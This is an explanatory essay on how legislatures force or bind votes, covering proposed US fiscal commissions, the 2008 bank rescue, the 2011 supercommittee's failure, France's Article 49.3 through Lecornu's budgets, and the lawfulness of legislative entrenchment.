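Members of Congress keep proposing fiscal commissions. The House Budget Committee approved the Fiscal Commission Act by 22 votes to 12 in January 2024, but it did not become law. Supporters introduced a new version in the House in 2025 and a similar one in the Senate in March 2026. *Senators Introduce Fiscal Commission Act*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, compares the two newer bills. Both would create a commission of 12 members of Congress and four nonvoting outside experts. A plan would need a majority of the 12, with at least two votes from each party, and each house would then vote on it without amendments.

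These rules would make it easier for a plan to leave the commission than it was under Simpson-Bowles, but 41 senators could still block it with a filibuster. If the plan failed, existing law would stay in place. Social Security would eventually face automatic cuts again, but Brookings cites projections that the program's trust fund will run out in 2034, which is too far away to force a deal as the 1983 deadline did.

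A rival bill, Congress' *Sustainable Budget Act of 2025* (2025), would require 12 votes from an 18-member commission, including at least four from each party. Simpson-Bowles would have fallen one vote short even under that lower threshold. The president would then turn the commission's report into a bill and could leave out some recommendations with an explanation. This would give the president more power over the package than BRAC did.

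The Cato Institute's *House Budget Committee Advances Fiscal Commission to Address Government Spending and Debt* sets out a plan under which recommendations approved by the president would take effect unless Congress rejected them, as under BRAC. They would not need 60 votes in the Senate. Altman and colleagues argue that the Constitution requires Congress itself to decide on taxes and spending, but Congress gave a board similar powers over Medicare payments in 2010.

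In September 2026 the House Budget Committee held a hearing in Dallas on creating a fiscal commission. Jason Smith, the Republican chair of the House tax committee, said that lawmakers "really don't need a commission to tell us to do our job", according to Roll Call's *Fiscal commission weighed as tool to fight soaring debt* (2026). Former senator Rob Portman, one of the 12 senators who stopped the veterans' commission in 2022, wanted a commission whose plan the Senate could not amend "to death".

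The sponsors had scheduled the new commission's first vote for 4 to 13 November 2026, just after the midterm elections, with a possible extension to April 2027. The November dates passed without a commission. Republicans lost both houses in the elections, and most of their remaining programme then stalled, as Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*. In *The lame-duck session gives Congress an opportunity to act*, Walker and the economist Steve Hanke (2026) suggested attaching the House bill to a temporary spending bill or an increase in the debt limit. If Congress does not pass the House bill before the new members take office in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

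## What happens if the vote fails: the 2008 bank rescue and the 2011 supercommittee

A guaranteed vote helps a package only if enough legislators believe that a no vote would lead to something worse, or that voters would blame them for it. In September 2008 the House rejected a bank rescue, and the stock market fell the same day. In 2011 Congress set its own penalty, automatic spending cuts that would take effect if a joint committee failed to produce a deficit-reduction plan, but the committee failed anyway.

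### The House rejects the rescue

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for the largest bankruptcy in history on 15 September 2008. The US government took over the insurer AIG the next day. The day after that, a few large money market funds, which savers had treated as almost risk-free, lost money. On 19 September the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve asked congressional leaders for the power to intervene. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability* (2008), a three-page draft bill circulated that weekend.

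The U.S. Treasury's draft, *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008), would have let the Treasury secretary buy mortgages and related securities from financial institutions on whatever terms the secretary chose, with up to $700 billion outstanding at once. The secretary would have had to consider the stability of the financial system and the protection of taxpayers, and report to Congress within three months of first using the power. No court or agency could have reviewed the secretary's decisions. The power to buy would have lasted two years.

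Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts that a drafter can ask for a great deal when the consequences of a failed vote are frightening. But the rescue was an ordinary bill, with no special procedure to protect the Treasury's text, and Congress rewrote it. The Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession is just beginning* reported that the final law included an oversight board and required steps to help homeowners avoid foreclosure.

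President Bush and congressional leaders urged members to pass the bill, but the House defeated it on 29 September by 205 votes to 228. More than two-thirds of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats opposed it, according to PBS NewsHour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008). Binder and Spindel (2008), in *The Financial Bailout Bill Heads Back to the House*, described a revolt by ordinary members of both parties against an extremely unpopular bill. The election was five weeks away, and a vote to help banks was certain to anger many constituents, while the harm from rejecting the bill was still a forecast.

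That changed within hours. Share prices were plunging before the House announced the result, and the Dow Jones industrial average, an index of large US companies, fell 777 points that day. Voters rarely see so clearly what a vote in Congress may have cost them.

### The Senate's additions and the second vote

The Senate passed a new version on Wednesday 1 October by 74 votes to 25. The new version raised the limit on federal insurance for bank deposits from $100,000 to $250,000. It added tax breaks for research, hybrid cars, disaster victims and teachers who bought their own classroom supplies. It also protected 24 million taxpayers from the alternative minimum tax, a parallel income tax that mainly affects better-off households. News reports put the cost of the tax package at between $110 billion and $150 billion. The bill also required many employers' health plans that covered mental illness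 to cover it on the same terms as physical illness.

On Friday 3 October the House passed the Senate's version by 263 votes to 171, with 172 Democrats and 91 Republicans in favour. The television station ABC30 reported that 33 Democrats and 25 Republicans had switched from no to yes. One Democrat had switched from yes to no, and one Republican who missed Monday's vote supported the bill on Friday.

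The House had refused one package and received a more generous one four days later. Under a strict take-it-or-leave-it procedure, Monday's vote would have ended the matter. Members might then have been more reluctant to vote no, but if they had voted the bill down anyway, nobody could have revised it.

### Whether the market fall or the additions won the vote

Many of the members who switched said that the market fall and their constituents had changed their minds. Roll Call's *Economic Unease Boosted Bailout* (2008) quotes Jim Ramstad, a Minnesota Republican, who had heard from hundreds of small businesses that couldn't get credit and hundreds of older people worried about their pension funds. Joe Knollenberg, a Michigan Republican, said that far more constituents had called in support of the plan than the week before. He had also heard from car industry executives and added, "I've never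 talked to so many bank presidents in my life." The Washington Times (2008) also reported that the tone of the angry calls flooding members' offices had changed.

Others pointed to the new provisions. Sue Myrick, a North Carolina Republican, defended Monday's no vote because it had brought changes such as the higher limit on deposit insurance. Roy Blunt, who counted votes for the Republicans, said the higher insurance limit and the tax breaks had appealed to members of the party. John Yarmuth, a Kentucky Democrat, still hated the bill, but "a little less", and thought doing nothing was too risky. A few members had other reasons. Elijah Cummings, a Maryland Democrat, said Barack Obama, then the Democratic candidate for president, had promised to make changing the bankruptcy laws to help homeowners a top priority.

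Members' explanations are weaker evidence than the number of switches, because a politician who switched for a tax break would probably rather talk about the economy. On Monday's figures, 12 switches would have been enough to pass the bill, so the additions alone could plausibly have done it. But 58 members switched, and the bill would still have passed on Friday if 45 of them had voted no again. Assuming that no member voted against the bill because of the additions, they were essential only if at least 46 of the 58 would have voted no without them. Fox News' *Converts to Bailout Bill Numbered 58 in House* reports that top Democrats thought the tax cuts had made little difference and that the shift in public opinion would have been enough.

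The best statistical evidence comes from Mian, Sufi and Trebbi's *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (2009; published in the American Economic Review in 2010). They compared representatives' votes with their ideology, their donations from the financial industry and the economic circumstances of their districts. On 3 October, representatives whose donations were one standard deviation higher, measured on a logarithmic scale, were about 6 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Representatives with more constituents working in finance were also more likely to support the rescue, while conservatives were less likely to support it.

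Donors may give to politicians who already agree with them, so the link between donations and votes does not prove that money changed votes. Mian and colleagues looked at 24 representatives who were not seeking re-election and no longer needed campaign money. Past donations were unrelated to how these members voted. This suggests that donations did influence the others, although 24 is a small group and retiring members may differ in other ways.

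Mian and colleagues also found that Monday's opponents were more likely to switch if their districts had more mortgage defaults or more people working in finance, and less likely if they were very conservative. Democrats were also more likely to switch if more households in their districts had incomes above $200,000. The researchers chose that income level because such households own the most shares and bonds, and they argue that the market fall had mobilised them. However, these households were also likely to benefit from the higher deposit insurance and alternative minimum tax relief added to the bill, which could partly explain the result.

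The market fall probably had more influence than the additions to the bill, because it changed what constituents were asking for and because nearly five times as many members switched as the bill needed. The additions probably widened the majority, especially among Republicans, and may have given members a way to explain their support for a bill they had rejected on Monday.

### How the Treasury used the money

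The stated plan was to buy mortgage-related assets that banks could not easily sell. On 13 October, ten days after the House vote, the Treasury announced that it would instead buy shares in banks, which gave them new capital directly. Mian and colleagues cite work by Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales, who used movements in financial prices around the announcement to show that the new plan transferred substantial wealth from taxpayers to the financial industry.

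The draft of 20 September defined the assets the Treasury could buy as mortgages and related securities, which would not clearly have included ordinary bank shares. The law that Congress passed gave the Treasury more discretion over what to buy. Some flexibility made sense, since officials had written the original plan in days and the crisis was still changing. But members had debated a plan to buy bad mortgages, and they approved a sum of money with broad discretion over how to spend it. A ban on amendments would not prevent this mismatch, because it only restricts changes to the text before the vote.

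### The penalty Congress wrote for itself

In the summer of 2011 the government was close to the legal limit on its borrowing, and Republicans threatened to vote against raising the limit without a deal on the deficit. President Obama signed the Budget Control Act on 2 August. It raised the borrowing limit and capped much of the government's annual spending for ten years, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to save $917 billion. It also created the supercommittee to find at least another $1.5 trillion.

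The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* explains that the party leaders in each house appointed three members each to the committee, making six Democrats and six Republicans. A plan needed seven votes, so at least one member would have to side with the other party. This was an easier test than the one Simpson-Bowles had failed the year before. The committee could propose changes to any tax or programme. If it approved a bill by 23 November, both houses could vote on it without amendments or a filibuster. The bill would still have had to pass a Republican House and a Democratic Senate.

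If no committee bill saving at least $1.2 trillion became law by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts known as sequestration would begin on 2 January 2013. CQ Weekly put the cuts at $492 billion from defence and $492 billion from domestic spending over nine years, or about $55 billion a year from each. The other $216 billion would come from lower interest payments. Social Security was exempt, as was Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Cuts to Medicare, the health programme for older people, could not exceed 2 per cent.

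Negotiation researchers call such a threat a penalty default. Congress put both defence and domestic programmes at risk so that each party would have something to lose. The threat was supposed to produce a compromise, and Congress did not expect to need the cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) quotes an author of the 1985 law that introduced sequestration as saying "it was never the objective" to trigger it.

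*Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin 2013), a report by a task force of political scientists, recommends penalty defaults, private meetings, repeated contact and neutral technical expertise as ways to help politicians reach agreement. The supercommittee had a penalty, met mostly in private and had official estimates of what each proposal would save. But the task force limited its advice to disputes in which both sides could gain from a deal, and it is not clear that the two parties saw the deficit that way in 2011.

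### Why the supercommittee failed

The co-chairs, Democratic senator Patty Murray and Republican representative Jeb Hensarling, announced on 21 November that the committee could not agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Super committee fails to agree on deficit-reduction plan* (2011) reports that Republicans refused to raise taxes substantially and wanted to save money mainly on Medicare and other domestic programmes. Democrats wanted a more even mix of tax increases and spending cuts.

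Dave Camp, a Republican member of the supercommittee, blamed Democrats for demanding at least $1 trillion in tax increases (House Ways and Means Committee, *Camp Statement on Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction*, 2011). Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, blamed Republicans for insisting on tax cuts for people earning more than $1 million a year (Pelosi's office, *Pelosi Statement on Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction*, 2011).

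Congress had made the automatic cuts an unpleasant penalty, but each party may have found them easier to accept than the other party's offer. A Republican who cared most about taxes could prefer the cuts to the Democrats' plan because they included no tax increases. The cuts also spared Social Security and Medicaid and limited the damage to Medicare, so a Democrat who cared most about those programmes could prefer them to the Republicans' plan.

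The penalty was also 13 months away, with a presidential election in between. Gleckman, in *Five Reasons Why the Deficit Super Committee Failed*, compared this to warning a teenager in 2011 that he would be grounded in 2013 if he skipped that night's homework. McManus (2011), in *The super committee that wasn't*, thought the real deadline was January 2013 and that members knew it. Both parties could hope that the election would strengthen their position. Democrats had another reason to wait, because George W. Bush's tax cuts were due to expire in December 2012 and taxes would then rise unless Congress acted.

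Many members doubted that the cuts would ever take effect. On the day the committee gave up, Howard McKeon, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, promised a bill to stop the defence cuts. Obama threatened to veto any attempt to undo the cuts without a balanced plan to replace them, according to The Week's *No deal on deficit reduction*. This made a simple repeal unlikely, but Congress and the president could still agree to soften the cuts.

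These doubts mattered because they lowered the expected harm from refusing a compromise. Suppose the automatic cuts would do a party 10 units of harm, and a compromise would do it 6. If the cuts are certain, the party should accept the compromise. If it thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the cuts will happen, their expected harm is 0.4 × 10, or 4, and it should refuse. Making the cuts harsher might not help. If doubling their harm to 20 made Congress so much keener to repeal them that the chance fell to 20 per cent, the expected harm would still be 4. Riedl (2019) likewise argues in *Getting to Yes*, a history of budget negotiations, that politicians will ignore a penalty default that is too weak and may repeal one that is too strong.

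The automatic cuts may have made it easier for the supercommittee to fail. Roll Call's *Sequester Becomes Silver Lining* (2011) reported that the cuts were reassuring investors. A brokerage analyst expected no immediate downgrade of US government debt, but thought the rating agencies might reconsider if Congress cancelled the cuts. Roll Call's *Super Committee Was Never About Deficit Reduction* (2011) argued that members would have been under far more pressure without a fallback. Some could say the process had not really failed, because spending would fall anyway.

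Even without the fallback, the supercommittee might not have reached a deal. Simpson-Bowles had no automatic penalty and did not produce a deal either. Investors might have stayed calm anyway. A writer in The Hill, who had expected the special procedures to force a deal, pointed out afterwards that US government debt looked safe next to Europe's.

Voters did not put much pressure on either party alone. Gallup found that most Republicans and independents blamed both parties' supercommittee members equally, while Democrats were more likely to blame Republicans. A party has little reason to make a painful concession if it expects its opponents to share the blame for failure. Most members of Congress also never had to vote on a plan.

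### How later deals softened the cuts

The members who expected Congress to undo the cuts were partly right. A law passed at the start of January 2013 postponed the cuts until March and reduced that year's total by $24 billion. The cuts then took effect, but Congress raised the spending limits for every year from 2014 to 2021 in four later deals. The table's figures for these increases come from the Congressional Research Service, and each covers two budget years. The last column covers mandatory spending, such as Medicare, which continues without an annual vote.

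| Deal | Budget years | Added for defence | Added for other programmes | Cuts to mandatory spending extended to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014 and 2015 | $31 billion | $31 billion | 2023 |
| 2015 | 2016 and 2017 | $40 billion | $40 billion | 2025 |
| 2018 | 2018 and 2019 | $165 billion | $131 billion | 2027 |
| 2019 | 2020 and 2021 | $171 billion | $150 billion | 2029 |

Changing the cuts took a new law, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, so the parties had to cooperate. Some members insisted that any increase be the same for defence and domestic programmes, and the deals of 2013 and 2015 followed that rule. Republicans who wanted to restore defence spending therefore had to accept more domestic spending, and Democrats who wanted more domestic spending had to accept more for defence. Congress had threatened to cut both to make the parties agree on reducing the deficit, but the threat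 later helped them agree to spend more.

Congress at first offset the cost of raising the spending limits, according to the official forecasts in the Congressional Research Service's *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits*. The 2013 deal's higher limits were forecast to add $62 billion to spending over ten years, while its other provisions would reduce deficits by $85 billion. The figures for the 2015 deal were almost equal, at $79 billion and $80 billion. The 2018 deal's higher limits would add $290 billion, and its other provisions would save only $38 billion.

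Some of the savings were also far in the future. Three of the deals extended the cuts to mandatory spending by two years. The 2015 deal extended them by one, after a separate law had already added a year. Members could therefore spend more immediately and leave a later Congress to accept or cancel the cuts. By 2019 the deals had made the original limits look unrealistic. The limits for 2020 were due to fall by $126 billion, or 10 per cent, from the year before, but Congress raised them above the 2019 level.

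The penalty still had some effect. Congress cut spending in 2013, and the first two deals replaced part of the automatic cuts with other savings. But those deals were much smaller than the one the supercommittee was supposed to reach, and they left the dispute over taxes and Medicare largely unresolved.

### Why one default changed votes and the other did not

The two defaults differed in several ways that affected members' choices.

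| | Bank rescue, 2008 | Supercommittee, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from failure | Falling share prices and less credit | Automatic spending cuts |
| Timing | The same day | 13 months later |
| Could Congress cancel it? | No, though it could pass another rescue | Yes, by passing a law |
| Who was visibly responsible? | The 228 members who voted no | Twelve committee members, with blame split between the parties |
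| Protection from amendments | None guaranteed by law | Guaranteed, but never used |
| Result | Passed four days later | No plan |

Share prices fell after the House rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008. Members who had voted no could not undo that fall, and the obvious way to limit further damage was to support a new rescue. In November 2011, members who disliked the automatic cuts had at least three alternatives to a deal. They could wait for the election, try to repeal the cuts, or accept them as better than the other party's plan.

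What happened in January 2013 suggests that timing mattered. The Congress that had seen the supercommittee fail more than a year earlier faced the automatic spending cuts and a large tax increase within days of each other, and it passed a law addressing both. Riedl attributes the deal to the expiring tax cuts, because letting them lapse would have raised taxes across the board, which neither party wanted. But Congress mainly delayed the spending cuts, which suggests that an imminent penalty can force members to act without making them solve the underlying problem.

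Riedl compared 14 budget negotiations since 1980 on three conditions, which were a penalty default, public support and a willingness on both sides to bargain in good faith. Talks that met at least two of them always succeeded, while talks that met one or none almost always failed. A penalty was therefore neither necessary nor enough. In 1997 the parties agreed on a balanced-budget plan without one, but two government shutdowns in the winter of 1995–96 did not produce a deal. Riedl, a former Republican Senate aide who took part in several of the later talks, judged the conditions after the outcomes were known, when it is easy to see good faith in talks that succeeded.

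Other differences between 2008 and 2011 weaken the comparison. The president, congressional leaders of both parties and both presidential candidates supported the bank rescue before the October vote. Gleckman argues that neither Obama nor the leaders in Congress pushed hard for a supercommittee deal. The rescue also needed only 12 more votes after its first defeat, while the supercommittee had to settle a dispute that had divided the parties for years. Even a faster or harsher penalty might not have produced a supercommittee deal.

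A penalty can work even if Congress has the power to cancel it. In 1983, as Riedl notes, Congress could have used general taxes to keep paying full Social Security benefits after the pension fund ran out, but it passed a reform instead. That shortage was months away and would have hurt voters in every district. The automatic cuts of 2011 were further away, and voters were less likely to notice many of them.

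The default outcome in 2008 had a serious drawback of its own. Warnings from the president, the Treasury and congressional leaders did not win the September vote, and dozens of members changed their minds only after investors and savers had suffered a loss that the rescue was supposed to prevent.

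## Passing a bill without a vote: France's Article 49.3

When the French government invokes Article 49.3 of the constitution, a bill passes the National Assembly, the lower house, unless a majority of all its members vote to bring down the government. The 2008 bank rescue, by contrast, needed a majority of legislators to vote for it.

### How the article works

The Assemblée nationale's *La mise en cause de la responsabilité du Gouvernement* describes the Article 49.3 procedure. The prime minister first discusses using it with the cabinet, then tells the Assembly that the government is staking its survival on a bill. Debate on the bill stops at once. Deputies have 24 hours to file a motion of censure signed by a tenth of them. If nobody files one, the bill passes. Otherwise, the Assembly must wait at least 48 hours before voting on the motion. The motion needs an absolute majority of the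 Assembly's members, which is 289 when all 577 seats are filled. If it succeeds, the bill fails and the government must resign.

Only deputies who favour censure vote, so staying away has the same effect as supporting the government. Suppose 190 deputies support a bill, 230 oppose it, and 157 dislike it but don't want the government to fall. If those 157 abstain in an ordinary vote, the bill loses by 190 to 230. Under Article 49.3, the 230 opponents are 59 votes short of the majority needed for censure, so the bill passes. In *The Vote of Confidence in Parliamentary Democracies*, Huber (1996) compared 18 countries and found that only Belgium and Germany also counted abstentions in the government's favour.

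Article 49.3 corrected a flaw in the constitution of the Fourth Republic (1946–58). A simple majority could then defeat a bill on which the government had staked its survival, but removing the government took an absolute majority, so a government could lose its bill and legally stay in office. Politicians, mainly on the left, had discussed similar devices for years, according to La Grande Conversation's *Vie et mort du 49.3* (2023), although critics often describe the article as Charles de Gaulle's attack on parliament. In January 1958 the prime minister, Félix Gaillard, proposed a version that would have made the opposition name the next prime minister in its censure motion.

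At first, governments could use the article on any bill, as often as they liked. Since a 2008 constitutional reform, they can use it only on state budgets, social security financing bills, and one other bill per parliamentary session. Passing one budget can take several uses, because the government may need the article at each reading and for separate parts of the text.

### Why a government with a majority might use it

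The obvious reason to use Article 49.3 is that the government lacks the votes, but Huber argued that it also helps parties on the same side manage their differences. His *Restrictive Legislative Procedures in France and the United States* (1992) examined Article 49.3 together with the package vote, which lets the French government demand a single vote on a text containing only the amendments it accepts. Governments used both procedures on the kinds of bills that often get closed rules in Congress, such as those that distribute public money.

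Suppose one coalition party has accepted a farm subsidy in return for a tax cut, and an opponent proposes an amendment to delete the subsidy. The party's voters would like it to support the amendment, but doing so would wreck the deal, and voting against it would embarrass the party. Article 49.3 spares the party this choice by letting the government pass the bill without a vote on the amendment.

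Huber's 1996 model takes the kind of bargaining that Romer and Rosenthal studied and adds the threat that the government will fall. In the earlier example of a safety rule, the default was 0 and the median member wanted 4, so a drafter who wanted the strictest possible rule could get 8. Now suppose a party that wants 4 holds the deciding votes, and would lose ministries, influence and perhaps seats in an early election if it brought down the government. If it considers that loss as bad as a rule three steps further from its ideal, it will accept any rule up to 11.

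The party could avoid a confrontation by voting for 11, but its voters would see it do so. It may prefer to demand 4 in public, wait for the prime minister to invoke the article, and then decline to vote for censure. The same law passes, but the party's record looks better. Huber therefore concluded that supporting parties often provoke the use of such procedures on purpose. In the model, prime ministers use them more often when these parties gain more from showing voters how they differ, and less often when the prime minister would lose more support by doing so.

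In Britain, John Major used a similar threat to reverse a defeat over the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. The House of Commons rejected his motion on the treaty on 22 July 1993. He then made the policy a question of confidence and announced that a defeat would mean an election, which polls suggested his party would lose badly. Rebels in his party gave way, and he won by 339 to 299. They had to vote for the policy in public, while French rebels can let a bill through by not voting.

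### Majority and minority governments

How often a government uses Article 49.3 depends heavily on whether it has a majority. The figures for 1988–93 and from 2012 onwards come from the Assemblée nationale.

| Period | Government's position in the Assembly | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–93 | No absolute majority | 39 |
| 1993–2007 | Majority | 6 |
| 2012–17 | Majority, with open rebels | 6, on two bills |
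| 2017–22 | Majority for most of the period | 1 |
| June 2022 to January 2024 | No absolute majority | 23 |

In the first two rows, governments without a majority used the article 39 times in five years, while those with one used it six times in the next fourteen. The 2008 limit cannot explain this difference, since both periods came before it. The difference suggests that governments use the article mainly to make up for missing votes.

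Divided majorities explain some of the other uses. In 1979 the Gaullists, who belonged to Prime Minister Raymond Barre's majority, refused to vote for his budget but would not join the left in censuring him, much as Huber's model predicts. Manuel Valls, a Socialist prime minister, used the article in 2015 and 2016 to get two economic bills past rebels in his own party. Huber also found, according to Godbout and Foucault (2015), that governments used the package vote more often when they had no majority or an ideologically mixed one.

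Between 2017 and 2022, the government used Article 49.3 only once, to overcome obstruction. It had a comfortable majority for a pension reform in 2020, but its opponents had tabled tens of thousands of amendments. The Assembly's fact sheet describes this use as contrary to the article's original logic.

It can also be hard to tell whether a bill lacks a majority or has one that doesn't want to be seen voting for it. A minority government survives because some party outside it chooses not to vote for censure. That party may want the bill to pass without its support, or may simply fear an election, and its vote on censure would be the same in either case.

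### The pension reform of 2023

President Emmanuel Macron campaigned in 2022 on raising the minimum pension age from 62 to 65. His party then lost its majority in the Assembly, and his prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, needed votes from the conservative party Les Républicains. She settled on an age of 64 and offered a higher minimum pension for people with full careers. The Senate passed the bill, but the government was unsure how many conservative deputies would support it. On 16 March 2023, shortly before the Assembly was due to vote, Borne invoked Article 49.3.

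Four days later, a censure motion from a small centrist group won 278 votes, nine short of the 287 it needed with four seats vacant. Nineteen conservatives voted for it. The reform became law, but the vote did not establish whether a majority supported it, because some of the 295 deputies who did not vote to remove the government might have opposed the bill or abstained on it.

The reform also exposed a gap in the 2008 limit. The government had written the reform as an amendment to the year's social security budget, so passing it under Article 49.3 did not count as the one use Borne was allowed on an ordinary bill.

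### The fall of the Barnier government

By 18 October 2023, prime ministers had used the article 102 times, according to L'Echo du Mardi's *Quels Premiers ministres ont le plus utilisé le 49.3*. Michel Barnier's government was the first to fall as a result of using it. He took office in September 2024, after an early election had left no group with a majority, and he depended on the far-right National Rally not to join the left in a censure vote.

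Barnier made several concessions to the National Rally on the 2025 budgets. He dropped a tax increase on electricity and a plan to reduce refunds for medicines. The party also wanted him to abandon a delay in raising pensions with inflation, but he did not go far enough to satisfy it. On 2 December he invoked Article 49.3 on the social security budget. Two days later the left and the National Rally together cast 331 votes for censure, 43 more than they needed.

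Barnier's concessions may have encouraged further demands by showing how badly he needed the party's restraint. Going without a budget was also less drastic than it sounds, because parliament can pass a special law that lets the state keep collecting taxes and repeat the previous year's spending. The opposition could therefore reject Barnier's budget without shutting down public services, and parliament passed such a law that December.

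The next prime minister, François Bayrou, used the article in February to pass the 2025 budgets. He had first won over enough Socialists by reopening talks on pensions and dropping a plan to cut 4,000 teaching posts.

### Lecornu's promise

Bayrou lost an ordinary confidence vote in September 2025. On 3 October his successor, Sébastien Lecornu, promised not to use Article 49.3, so that deputies would have to debate the budgets and vote on them. He still faced censure motions from the opposition. According to *Budget 2027*, from the French parliament's television channel LCP, he survived them by offering to suspend the 2023 pension reform, and the Socialists abstained in return.

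The promise worked for one of the two budgets. The Socialists voted for the social security budget, which passed in December by an ordinary vote. Deputies amended the state budget's revenue section so heavily that almost nobody supported the result, and the Assembly rejected it in November by 404 votes to 1.

In January 2026 Lecornu broke his promise not to use Article 49.3 and invoked it on the state budget. He had first offered one-euro meals to all students and a higher benefit for low-paid workers. He narrowly escaped censure (24matins, *Budget 2027, le pari risqué du gouvernement pour éviter l'impasse*, 2026) and used the article again to complete the budget. The Socialists let the budget through without having to vote for it.

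These results suggest that a French minority government can pass a budget by ordinary vote if it concedes enough, though suspending the pension reform was a very large concession that Lecornu could offer only once. They also suggest that a minority government still has to bargain when it uses Article 49.3. The parties then bargain, usually in private, over whether they will vote for censure rather than over amendments to the bill.

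### The 2027 budget

The Assembly rejected the 2027 state budget at first reading, and the bill went to the Senate in its original form, according to RTL's *Budget 2027 : retour à la copie du gouvernement, examen au Sénat* (2026). Lecornu wanted both budgets finished before Christmas. The 2025 and 2026 state budgets had each passed only after the year had begun.

Without a majority, the prime minister could use either Article 49.3 or an ordinance, a government decree with the force of law. The Straits Times' *French PM takes step towards passing budget without a vote* (2026) explains that if deputies removed the government under Article 49.3, the budget would fall too. An ordinance would put the initial budget into effect even if deputies then removed the government. No government has used an ordinance for a budget since the present constitution began in 1958, and legal experts regard it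 as a last resort.

An ordinance would protect the text better, but it would probably bring back the October draft without the compromises made since. Lecornu pointed out that some of the draft's provisions were already out of date. The lack of compromises also makes an ordinance a poor basis for a deal, because the parties that might spare the government want changes. On 2 December the National Rally said it would vote against the government if the budget broke the link between pensions and inflation and could not be amended.

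By 7 December Lecornu was preparing to use the article. He announced measures for school and university students that day and met the Socialist leaders in the afternoon. LCP expected him to invoke it the next day on the opening part of the social security budget, with a censure vote on Friday 11 December. The left-wing party France Unbowed had already announced a motion. The Socialists were taking a harder line than the year before, with the presidential election less than five months away. Huber's model would predict this, since parties gain more from opposing the government in public as an election approaches. But the model assumes that a prime minister can identify which parties' support is needed and what they will accept, and Barnier's fall shows that a prime minister can misjudge this.

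### Public reaction and the power to dismiss

Article 49.3 was unpopular long before 2023. *Est-il un article de la constitution de 1958 aussi décrié* (2019) cites a YouGov poll from May 2016 in which more than half of French people opposed its use for any kind of reform, and 71 per cent opposed its use for Valls's labour law. Polls in March 2023 found large majorities against its use on pensions.

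Borne's decision set off nightly, sometimes violent protests in Paris and other cities. The unions had been organising marches since January, so much of the anger was about the reform itself. The interior ministry counted about 1.28 million marchers on 7 March, before she invoked the article, and about 1.09 million on 23 March, a week after. These counts do not show that the article brought more people to the marches, though it probably changed the tone of the protests and gave opponents a second grievance.

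Defenders reply that the Assembly can always stop the bill by dismissing the government, as it did when it brought down Barnier. But this makes deputies decide on the bill and the government together. In 2023, a conservative deputy who disliked the new pension age but preferred Borne to any likely successor could not vote on the pension age alone, and Macron could have responded to a successful motion by calling an election. The defenders' argument is most convincing for bills so important that deputies would judge the government by them anyway.

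Deputies can also reopen the issue later. The 2023 reform survived the censure vote, but two and a half years later Lecornu had to suspend it to keep his own government in office.

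## Whether a legislature can bind itself to a future vote

French deputies can't set aside Article 49.3 by a majority vote, because it is part of the constitution. The US procedures for base closures and trade agreements have much weaker protection. Congress wrote them into ordinary laws, and either house can set aside the parts that apply to it.

### Why either house can drop the rules

When Congress writes an expedited procedure into a statute, it adds a clause recognising "the constitutional right of either House to change the rules" at any time. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) wrote that they knew of no such statute without this clause. The House customarily readopts these statutory procedures at the start of each Congress, according to the procedural manual *House Practice*.

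Many changes to these procedures are harmless. Two changes to the base-closure procedure, for example, did not put the closures at risk. The Congressional Research Service records that in 1989 the House agreed unanimously that nobody could call up the resolution against the first base-closure list before 18 April, about a month after the law would have allowed it. In 1993 the Senate cut its debate on that year's list from two hours to one.

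The House made a more serious change in April 2008. President George W. Bush had sent Congress a bill to carry out a trade agreement with Colombia, over the objections of Democratic leaders, who were concerned about violence against Colombian trade unionists. Two days after the bill arrived, the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the fast-track timetable for that agreement. Beth notes that neither house took floor action on the bill in that Congress. Congress approved the agreement only in 2011, after President Obama resubmitted it and Colombia accepted a plan to protect union members.

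Suspending the timetable seems to have done the House little harm. Colombia and the Bush administration bore the delay, and House Democrats gained leverage over the agreement. Other governments also kept negotiating with the United States, and the Trans-Pacific Partnership talks went ahead even while fast track had lapsed altogether.

The Senate would find it harder to do the same. Senators can filibuster a resolution that suspends an expedited procedure, so passing one usually takes 60 votes or unanimous consent. The filibuster therefore helps to keep fast track in place, even though fast track was designed to bypass it. When Congress renewed fast track in 2015, some senators wanted the power that the House had used against Colombia, and they got a new kind of resolution for it, but opponents can filibuster that too.

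### Whether one Congress may bind the next

Entrenchment is an attempt by one legislature to stop a later one from changing a law or rule by ordinary means. Whether it is lawful, whether a court would enforce it, and whether legislators would suffer politically for ignoring it are separate questions. For example, legislators may keep a promise that no court would enforce, or break a lawful one without consequences.

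US courts have generally treated entrenchment as unlawful. In 1879, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio's legislature could move a county seat that an earlier law had "permanently established" in the town of Canfield. Posner and Vermeule, both law professors, argue that courts and scholars should abandon the rule against entrenchment.

A law might ban bicycles from a park and require a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. A later majority might try to repeal the two-thirds requirement first and then the ban. The original legislature can prevent this by also requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the two-thirds requirement. Entrenchment is therefore at least logically possible.

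Posner and Vermeule find nothing in the Constitution that forbids entrenchment, in which a legislature binds its successors. Article I lists several limits on Congress, including a ban on retroactive criminal laws, but does not mention entrenchment. Congress can also restrict its successors in ways that everyone accepts, such as borrowing money that they will have to repay or writing a law that expires unless they renew it. A legislature that dislikes cycling could cover a park's paths with gravel, and a later majority would have to pay for paving before anyone could ride there. Posner and Vermeule argue that if a legislature may impose that expense, it should also be able to make its successors find a two-thirds majority.

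They also think entrenchment can be useful, for example by letting members of Congress commit themselves to base closures before local pressure begins.

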